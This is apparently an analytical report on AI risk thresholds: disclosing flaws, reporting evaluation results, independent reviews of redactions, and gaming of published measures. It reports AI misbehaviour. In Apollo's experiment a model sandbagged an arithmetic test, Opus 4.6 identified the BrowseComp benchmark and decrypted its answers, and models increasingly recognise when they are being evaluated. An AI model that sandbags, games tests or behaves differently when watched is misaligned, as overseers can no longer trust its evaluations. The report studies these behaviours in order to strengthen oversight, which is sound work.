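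The project worked partly because the assumptions behind coordinated disclosure held unusually well. A few companies ran the safeguard, they could update it like any other software, and they wanted to cooperate. Waiting was also fairly safe. James Diggans of Twist told Michigan Public that the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, and that the number of people really attempting misuse "may be very close to zero". He has an interest in reassuring customers, and a company can't count the orders that slip past its screening. But if he is even roughly right, publishing in a hurry would have been more dangerous than waiting.

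Microsoft's accounts don't mention a deadline or what the group would have done if a manufacturer had refused to act. Another finder may face such a refusal, and probably can't phone a chief executive. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, points out that government and industry have no established channel for sharing information about biological risks from AI. The organisers of a threshold process should therefore agree in advance with DNA manufacturers, health agencies and a body such as IBBIS on who will receive a report, and decide who can act if the recipient does nothing. For a biological gap that takes a long time to close, that might mean going to a regulator after 90 days instead of to the public.

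None of this helps when the finding is a biological fact that nobody can fix. Whether to publish it then depends on weighing harms, and a deadline would only force that decision at an arbitrary time.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

AI developers have no standard procedure for handling flaws that outsiders report. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which returned at the end of the month. According to Hersman, Anthropic called the trigger a narrow jailbreak, and both sides made up the rules as they went along. An agreed severity scale and a neutral party to apply it would have given them a common account of what had gone wrong, though they might still have disagreed about the withdrawal.

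Hersman describes several proposals for regular channels between AI companies and the government, including a single federal point of contact for information about AI risks. Such a channel would help most with classified threats. Contributors who work for neither an AI company nor the government also need somewhere to report findings. A flaw in one model often exists in others, so a report to one company may leave its competitors exposed. A coordinator like CERT/CC could confirm the flaw and notify every affected developer.

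Testers also need legal protection. Someone who checks whether a hosted model will give dangerous help sends it much the same requests as an attacker, which usually breaks the company's terms of use. The company can close the tester's account or sue. In March 2024, hundreds of researchers and others published an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to do either to good-faith testers. In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and because it concerns security flaws, it may not cover testing whether a model gives hazardous advice about biology.

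An attacker who gets caught could claim to have been testing. This is a serious problem if the promise protects anyone who says so, but a smaller one if it protects only certain conduct. It could cover testers who register beforehand with an independent body, use harmless proxy questions where possible, stop once the flaw is clear, report it within a few days and share the model's answers with nobody else. An attacker has little reason to accept these conditions. They would also exclude some honest people who find a flaw by accident, so unregistered people should have a short period in which to report one.

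#### Bounties with confidentiality terms

Companies sometimes pay for findings. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that worked on all ten of its test questions about biology and chemistry. It chose the participants from applicants and required them to keep their prompts, the model's answers and their findings confidential.

Such terms make sense because an attacker can copy a jailbreak much more easily than build an attack from a typical software flaw, and the company may never be able to fix the model completely. But under them, the company alone decides whether the public hears of the jailbreak. The tester can't warn a competitor whose model has the same weakness, or correct the company if it later overstates its safeguards.

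Security researchers have long had the same worry. CERT/CC advises people who find a flaw to consider the legal effects of a non-disclosure agreement before reporting it. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* rules out taking part in any programme that forbids publication. That policy is reasonable for ordinary software, but it would keep a careful tester with a biology jailbreak out of the programmes most likely to want the finding.

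A better agreement would set separate rules for disclosing the method and disclosing that a flaw exists. The tester could promise to keep the method secret while it remains hazardous, but could still share it with a coordinator or regulator. After 90 days, either side could say that there was a flaw, how serious it was and whether the method still worked in a new test. Companies might accept this more readily if the coordinator first checked the wording for hazardous details.

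A threshold process can use the same arrangement for its own contributors. Within a day or two of receiving a finding, a vetted person should acknowledge it, tell the contributor who will see it and give a date for the next reply. Silence is what most often persuades a well-meaning finder to publish alone. About a week later, the organisers could post a notice on the model of Google's early alerts:

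> On 3 March, a contributor reported a weakness in the safeguards of [model]. The developer has until 1 June to fix it. An independent reviewer has seen the details and considers the weakness serious.

The notice puts pressure on the developer and shows the contributor that the report has not been forgotten. It suits a hosted model, where the developer can act quickly and many people are already looking for flaws. For an open-weight model, or a gap in a biological safeguard, even this little information may draw attackers to a weakness that nobody can fix by 1 June. In those cases, the organisers can instead include the finding in a yearly total, without naming the model or safeguard, and credit the contributor by name once the details are safe to discuss.

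## Report results so that outsiders can check them

After testing, the developer has to tell the public whether its model has crossed the threshold. Readers can't check the verdict without seeing the evidence, but publishing every question and answer would give attackers the hazardous material too.

Much of what readers need is harmless, though. Suppose a developer reports that its model never completed a certain dangerous task. If the model made only ten attempts, this is weak evidence, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time will still fail ten times in a row about once in 20:

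> 0.74^10 ≈ 5%

A model that fails 100 times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 3%, so readers need to know how many attempts it made. Publishing that number does not help an attacker.

Companies have often published too little detail for readers to interpret a result. In June 2025, the research group Epoch AI examined the biological risk tests that leading developers described when they released their models. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI thought readers could clearly interpret only the benchmark results, because example questions were usually available. For the other tests, readers had too little information to tell what a score meant. Yet a threshold for uplift depends heavily on tests other than benchmarks, such as trials with novices.

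### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, suggested how widely to share evaluation information. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers by who should see them. For eight of these, the tier depends on the evaluation's result.

| Who sees it | Usually stays in this tier | May move with the result |
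|---|---|---|
| The public | Research question, scientific domain, broad method, who took part, limitations, methods and results of public benchmarks | Models tested, sample tasks, how the scores were calculated, main findings |
| Trusted networks | In-depth methods | Full threat models, detailed interpretation, how testers enhanced the model |
| People who need it to act | Training data, private datasets | Weaknesses of a specific model |

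The developer publishes the research question and the domain, such as biology or virology. It states whether the test was a benchmark, a controlled trial or something else, and gives one example question from each benchmark with the hazardous words removed. It describes the participants' expertise, explains how it calculated the scores, and admits weaknesses such as a small sample. It also reports the main findings, including the model's accuracy and an overall level of risk, with and without safeguards. If a benchmark is public, the developer reports its methods and results in full.

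Trusted networks include government agencies, known researchers, other developers and key suppliers. They can see the full threat model, which details who might cause harm and how, although the Forum would keep the most severe threat models mostly private. They also get the in-depth methods and the techniques testers used to improve the model's performance, along with a detailed account of what success on harmless proxy tasks implies.

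Only parties such as the developer, the evaluator and security officials see private test sets, the data that made a particular model better at biology, and how to exploit that model. The Forum suggests sharing a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. This resembles coordinated disclosure in software. Nobody can repair existing copies of an open-weight model, so for these models the end of the set time should prompt a new review of the danger rather than automatic disclosure.

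The brief contradicts itself about whether to name a public model that has a serious weakness. It first recommends naming any tested model that is already publicly available, so that outside experts can help. Later it advises against naming a model with a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. The later advice is safer, at least until the weakness is fixed.

### Reporting that a model lacks an ability

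An attacker may learn how to use a model from the details of a test in which it succeeded at a dangerous task, whereas the details of a failure mostly show that the model is not much help. The Frontier Model Forum therefore lets developers publish little more than the overall level of risk when they find that a model has crossed a threshold.

Some experts the Forum consulted want developers to be more open when they claim that a model lacks an ability. Attackers have less to misuse in such a model, and the claim may let a company release it with weaker safeguards. Outsiders need to be able to find any mistake in the claim before the release.

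The argument is sound for the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards and how testers scored the answers, but it is much weaker for hazardous questions, because a later model may be able to answer them.

Varying the amount of detail can also reveal the result. If a developer publishes full details for four abilities and almost nothing for a fifth, readers will guess that the model did well on the fifth, and an attacker will know which ability to try. The developer can avoid this by choosing the report's format before testing begins and giving a single public verdict for a group of related abilities.

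A more basic problem is that the tiers come from the companies that must report. Some entries protect trade secrets as well as the public. For example, the Forum would keep training data private partly because of "proprietary concerns". A reader who notices an omission can't tell whether it protects the public or trade secrets, and the tiers don't make anyone responsible for checking.

### STREAM and outside attestation

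In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist that outsiders can use to grade a company's report on benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability. The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies.

| Group | One question it asks |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability? |
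| Construction and scoring | Who wrote the answer key, and did anyone check it? |
| Elicitation | Which version did testers use, and were its safeguards on? |
| Model's performance | How many runs were there, and how uncertain is the score? |
| Comparison with people | Who were they, and how did their test differ from the model's? |
| Interpretation | What evidence would show that the conclusion is wrong? |

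A report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The points measure only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test or a dangerous model.

The most useful criterion for thresholds is that developers report which scores would count as strong evidence and whether they decided this before the test. In one hypothetical example, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, and a higher score calls for more testing. Setting these ranges in advance stops developers from moving the pass mark after seeing the result.

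Under STREAM, a developer can leave hazardous details out of its report without losing points if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes that party's attestation. The attestation states that the party has seen the withheld details and what it concludes from them. This lets an outsider check the details, a role that the Forum's tiers don't assign to anyone.

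McCaslin and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, since some of them work for METR and SecureBio, which assess AI models and would be natural candidates to write attestations. But their proposal would give outsiders more information, so it is easier to trust than a company's reasons for giving less.

The two schemes overlap a good deal, but they differ on three kinds of detail.

| Detail | Frontier Model Forum | STREAM |
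|---|---|---|
| Example items | One question per benchmark, with hazards removed | One question and answer, with hazards removed, and whether they are typical |
| Threat models | Full version for trusted networks | Actor, type of misuse and worrying ability, in public |
| Elicitation | Mostly for trusted networks | In public, in enough detail to judge the result |

This report differs only slightly from STREAM on example items. STREAM's sample of good practice includes what looks like a real biology question with the sensitive words blacked out, plus a note that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. The note is a good idea, but a harmless substitute would be better than the blacked-out question. An independent reviewer could confirm the substitute's difficulty.

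The disagreement about threat models is mostly about how much detail a full description needs. STREAM's sample describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. Those details are as safe to publish in a report of results as in a threshold, and the exact obstacle that a model removes can be shared only within the trusted networks.

Elicitation, which means getting a model to do its best on a test, is the hardest case. If the testers did it badly, a low score is weak evidence of the model's real ability. But publishing the details of a successful method may help an attacker do the same. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that many experts favour publishing these methods, but it found no consensus. It suggests that developers might publish the hours spent or the general approach, such as giving the model tools. That is a reasonable minimum if an independent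 reviewer sees the full method and reports whether the effort was good enough, because the public can't tell much from the number of hours alone.

### A system card from September 2026

A system card is the report a company publishes with a new model. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company also judges "with some uncertainty" that the model can't replace the rare experts needed for a new weapon. Readers can see what the company concluded about both of its thresholds, as the Forum recommends.

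The card also includes some of the harmless detail that STREAM asks for. For one automated design task, people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use, a specialised chip, and a limit of one million tokens, the small units of text that models process. These details let a critic ask whether more time or tokens would have raised the model's score, without revealing how to make a weapon.

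The judgement about new weapons is harder to check, because most of the evidence came from a few experts who worked with the model and assessed its advice. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The public shouldn't see those conversations, so this is an obvious case for attestation. But the card discloses no independent assessment of the chemical and biological findings.

The card does have an outside statement on automated AI research. METR (2026) looked at scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and tested the model over ten working days. The card therefore has independent support on AI research, where most details could not help anyone build a weapon, but lacks it on the subject where they could. Even on AI research, readers may not get an outside verdict on the threshold. In its statement on Claude Opus 5.5 later that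 month, METR (2026) said it had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

An independent opinion on new weapons would have been especially useful because the decision was close. In June, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 was below the same threshold, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

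Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) explains that the company withholds some safety information because it could help malicious actors and some because it is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are legitimate, but they are too general for a reader to tell which one explains a particular omission.

The November card for Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model seemed to recognise a test and let this affect a choice. cheema (2026) complains in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, that the card barely estimates how this changed the model's behaviour. Readers therefore can't tell how far to discount the results.

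Anthropic deserves credit for stating its doubts openly in the 2026 cards, but Epoch AI's 2025 complaint still applies to some of the most important evidence.

### Independent reviews of redactions

Anthropic has given outsiders more to check in its risk reports, which set out the company's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first dealt with the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage people's work on their own initiative. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the report with and without its redactions and considered four questions:

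1. What kind of information did the company remove, and how much?
2. Do its public reasons hold up?
3. Is there a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's?
4. Do any redactions bear on the reviewers' disagreements with the report?

METR found that the redactions were small, marked where they occurred, and made for sound reasons. The answer to the fourth question is the most useful to an outsider, because it shows whether the missing text might change a reader's mind. Here, only the redacted details about differences between models were material. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise them, and Anthropic added some information to the public report.

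The review also led Anthropic to correct a mistake. The company first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to hide what it intends. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it could speak to only one, and it still depended largely on what Anthropic chose to tell it.

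METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers five redactions in a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labeled four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR accepted all five but found that one of the four was commercially sensitive information, not intellectual property. It also thought Anthropic could release part of one passage with little harm, and that the safety label should mention operational security too. These corrections are small, but an outsider who saw only the labels could not have made them.

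The reviewers also caught a misleading claim in the visible text. Anthropic had relied mainly on a staff survey to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. According to the report, none of the 16 participants thought it could do so within three months, even with better tools. But the system card showed that five had first said this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers after the company followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. A report that bases a threshold decision on a survey should include the original answers, which reveal nothing hazardous.

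A review of redactions can miss information that never entered the report. Anthropic privately told METR things that do not appear in the Opus 4.6 report, and METR did not assess whether the report should have included them. The same thing happened with a February 2026 report on automated research, which had no marked redactions for METR to judge, although the review relied heavily on non-public evidence. Reviewers should also list, in general terms, any important evidence that the public report leaves out.

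In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check the conclusions themselves.

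Anthropic said these redactions protect information that could speed up other AI developers. That is partly a commercial reason, though faster rivals could also make AI more dangerous. It is different from keeping weapons information from terrorists, and a report should not describe both simply as "safety".

Other companies have accepted some of the same scrutiny. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, except where noted, none of them redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

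### Redaction rules in California and the EU

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to report how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer may redact a document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

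Requiring companies to keep the original is a good rule, because a company that cites safety to hide bad news must still preserve the evidence. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it doesn't require anyone independent to compare the original with the published version before the model is released, when a correction would help most.

The EU's code of practice, which companies helped to draft, relies more on officials to check results. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. They publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A published model summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The company can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal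 sensitive commercial information.

Under the code, the full report goes to someone who can challenge it, but the public may see very little. SB 53 gives the public more but lets the company judge its own redactions. Neither requires the company to publish an independent statement about what it removed. A threshold process could combine the strengths of both by giving a public body the full report and publishing a version that carries that body's attestation.

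### Who attests, and who pays

Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. In October 2026 it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and it also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Several evaluators are better than one, since someone who understands automated research may know little about viruses. In a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Claude reviews part of the risk assessment. This may catch errors, but it doesn't replace an outside opinion.

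METR evaluated Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need fees from Anthropic. But AI companies provide METR with access and free use of their models. A reviewer that needs a company's permission to do its work has some reason to stay on good terms with that company, even when unpaid.

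A public body could remove much of that dependence by choosing the reviewer, requiring the company to grant access and paying the reviewer from a levy on all large developers. Public interest groups could again nominate some candidates. The company should be able to object to a reviewer who works for a competitor, but not to one who criticised its last model.

Control over the text matters as much as money. Anthropic could veto publication of the Opus 4.6 review. It had the same right over a later review of its August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic redacted nothing from that later review, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

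A veto can mislead readers even if every published review is honest. If a reviewer writes ten reviews, five of them critical, and the company blocks three of the critical ones, readers see seven reviews, only two of them critical. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this, and it let METR say publicly that METR was reviewing the Opus 4.6 report, so people might have noticed if no review had appeared. Still, a company should be able to remove only confidential details, and the reviewer should be free to disclose that the company removed something.

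Secrets can also leak from the reviewer. METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. For hazardous biology, reviewers should probably read the material on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions.

#### When the reviewer disagrees

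In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

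These criticisms show that the reviewers have some independence. They also show the limits of attestation, because a reviewer's doubts don't oblige the company to do anything. A threshold process needs a rule for cases where the reviewer can't confirm that the model is below the threshold. For example, the developer could apply the required safeguards at once, while a second reviewer gives an opinion within 30 days.

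Requiring both reviewers to object before a long halt would protect developers from one reviewer's mistake. Suppose each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of safe models and correctly objects to 80% of dangerous ones, and their errors are independent. Both would then object to 1% of safe models but only 64% of dangerous ones. This rule might be acceptable for the halt, since the safeguards would already be in place, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to require the safeguards.

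Cotra (2026) objects more fundamentally, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that the science of losing control of AI is too immature to give auditors settled methods, and that relying on an expert's private judgement makes such methods harder to develop. This is a strong argument for publishing more about automated research and the models' behaviour, where secrecy often protects a business, but a much weaker one for biological tests, where publishing the evidence could itself cause harm.

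Whoever attests should therefore give readers as much of the reasoning as possible. A useful statement might read:

> On 3 March we read the full test of [ability] and every answer from [model version]. The developer withheld the questions and its prompting method from the public, and we agree that publishing them would be dangerous. It also withheld the number of attempts, which we think it should release. We agree that the model scored below the threshold, but we doubt that the testers got the best results it can produce. The developer did not pay us. It removed one confidential detail from this statement and had no power to change our conclusions.

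The date and version matter because a statement can soon be outdated. METR (2026) published its summary on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but the observations date from 23 September and concern an early version of the model. By November, METR had completed a deeper assessment with far more internal information, and it advises readers to consult that instead.

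## Keep a published threshold from being gamed

A reviewer can confirm that a model scored below a threshold, but the score is useful only while it tracks how dangerous the model is. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it to control the economy. People now call this Goodhart's law and apply it to any measure that stops working once it becomes a target.

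This can happen without anyone cheating. In an experiment discussed in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, a page of short forum posts, researchers trained a model to write summaries that would be rated highly by a second model, which stood in for human readers. The summaries improved at first, but after too much training they read like gibberish. The second model still rated them highly, but people rated them poorly.

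A company wants a low score on a danger test, unlike on a leaderboard, and scoring low is much easier than scoring high. Any student can fail a chemistry exam, but getting top marks requires knowing chemistry. Scoring low on purpose is also harder to detect, since a deliberately wrong answer looks just like an honest mistake.

The main deterrent to sandbagging is that customers pay for capable models. A company can't make its model bad at programming without losing sales, but it loses almost no sales if the model does badly at tasks that only a weapons tester would set. Tests are therefore harder to sandbag when they measure skills that customers also want, such as solving problems in ordinary laboratory work.

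### How people have got around published criteria

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a close precedent, because an emissions test also rewards a low reading. The company installed software that detected the official test from signs such as the car's speed, steering wheel position and engine running time. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on roads with measuring equipment attached, and the EPA accused the company in September 2015.

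Nvidia legally got around a published limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that both exceeded a certain computing performance and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 chip met both conditions. Within weeks the company was offering the A800, which had the same computing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. A year later the government dropped the condition on data exchange and added one on performance relative to the chip's size. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new rule, and in April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20 too.

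Companies can also exploit a ranking by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. Some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 versions are equally good, the best score will be about two standard errors too high on average by chance, or 20 points if the standard error is 10. The website's operators disputed parts of the paper's analysis. On a danger test, a company could instead report the lowest of 27 scores, so it should have to disclose every attempt.

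SWE-bench Verified mostly wore out without anyone setting out to cheat. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the benchmark consists of 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and gave it up 18 months later. Over the last six of those months, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%, so OpenAI audited 27.6% of the problems, chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That amounts to about 82 problems:

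> 500 × 27.6% × 59.4% ≈ 82

A model that wrote correct code every time could fail all 82 and score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that models had trained on some of the problems and their solutions. These included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to *OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified After Finding 59% of Failed Tests Were Flawed* (Moen, 2026).

Training a model on a danger test's solutions could cause a false alarm, while a test with wrong answers in its answer key, like Humanity's Last Exam, could hide a dangerous model. These errors matter beyond leaderboards because OpenAI tracks coding abilities as part of its Preparedness Framework, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

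Compute thresholds have also become less useful even when no one tries to evade them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that the scale of training once seemed a good basis for regulation because scaling up took large amounts of computing power and energy, which regulators could track, and roughly predicted a model's capabilities. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, adds that Anthropic has wanted since June to have the threshold lowered to 10^25.

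| Case | Was it deliberate? | Would it have happened without publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Yes, and illegal | Probably not, because the software had to recognise a known procedure |
| Export limits | Yes, but legal | No, though exporters have to know the limits |
| Chatbot Arena | Yes, within the website's rules | Yes, because a company needs only its private scores |
| SWE-bench Verified | Mostly not | Partly, because the projects' code was already public |
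| Compute thresholds | No sign of it | Yes, because training methods improved anyway |

Secrecy would have helped most against Volkswagen, but the regulator would have needed to hide only when and how it tested the cars, not the emissions limit.

### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the test, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training data contain many tests and descriptions of them. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated than earlier models had. Anthropic encountered the same problem when auditing Mythos 5.2.

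A model can sometimes work out which test it is taking. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did this on two questions from BrowseComp, a public benchmark of 1,266 questions that require difficult web searches. The model suspected it was being tested, identified the benchmark, and found and decrypted the answers. A high score is the goal on BrowseComp, so this made the model look better at searching than it was.

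A model that recognises a danger test could score lower on it. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave several models an arithmetic test and a document they could read. One version of the document said that the developer would remove the models' arithmetic skill if they scored above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34% with that version and 99% with a version that gave it a reason to do well.

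This is good evidence that a model can sandbag when it is given the pass mark and the consequences of passing. It is weak evidence of how often models sandbag in real tests for dangerous capabilities, because the researchers supplied that information and the stakes were artificial. But a model trained on text that includes a published threshold may already have much of the information in Apollo's document.

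The problem will probably get worse. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of evaluations as they improve (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wrote this while proposing a capability limit that would not depend on giving models exam questions.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model then practises tasks and the developer rewards good results. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposed comparing models by their perplexity after pretraining, which measures how well they predict text.

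Suppose a model reads three tokens that it has not seen before. Just before each one, it gave the correct token a probability of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities:

> 1 ÷ (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(1/3) = 4

On average, the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model would have a lower perplexity. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which is about 1.39 here.

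OpenAI measured 13 of its models on text from its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

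Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, backed perplexity as a shared measure on 30 November. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

Perplexity has a great advantage over a test of weapons knowledge as a public measure, because people learn nothing about how to cause harm from the score. The only worry Pachocki stated about publishing OpenAI's scores was that competitors would learn how far the company had got.

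#### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One is that it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The figures below come from 机器之心's account. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

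| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit on perplexity might slow progress. Among 19 open-weight models, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year at the same perplexity, while the best models gained 13.3. So about half of the progress would have continued under the limit, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. The share might be higher if companies responded by putting more effort into reinforcement learning. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies'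 models.

Kaplan's objection about gaming is the most important one for people setting thresholds. According to 机器之心, he argues that a company could make a model's loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. It could do this through ordinary technical choices during pretraining, without weakening the finished model. The company could lower a broad capability score only by selling a worse product or lying about the result.

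A deliberately silly example shows how sensitive the measure is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would notice that at once, but a smaller flaw could also matter. Suppose that for one token in 100, a model gives the correct answer a probability 1,000 times lower than it otherwise would. Its log-perplexity rises by about 0.07:

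> 1/100 × ln 1,000 ≈ 0.07

GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761 and OpenAI's best internal model in November scored 0.732, a difference of 0.029. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a flaw in 1% of the tokens could hide an improvement more than twice that large.

How a company divides text into tokens also affects its model's perplexity. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity on that word is 16. The other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity per token is 4, though its prediction is no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a per-token limit would make Anthropic's models look more advanced. Measuring perplexity per character on the same text for every company would fix this fairly easily.

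Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour in automated audits. Scores fell from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest, where lower is better. But the strongest model also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may partly explain its better behaviour. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary.

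#### Whether to use it anyway

Kaplan works for OpenAI's main rival, which is a reason for some caution. But he isn't obviously recommending the measure that suits his employer. On the capability index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, so a limit based on the index might bind Anthropic first. (Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one.)

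People who favour stricter limits disagree about the proposal. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argues that perplexity is easy to game, while Davidmanheim thinks most other measures are worse. Larsen and colleagues would still adopt the limit. They think it is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument because it involves a number, and they think outside auditors would notice the most blatant tricks. They admit that auditors might struggle to say what counts as gaming if a company changed its training method for reasons that could be legitimate.

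They also warn that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in place. If someone stole those methods, or if a company broke the limit, progress could suddenly jump. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) suggests that the share of development work done by AI and people's ability to monitor AI systems deserve at least as much attention as measures of performance.

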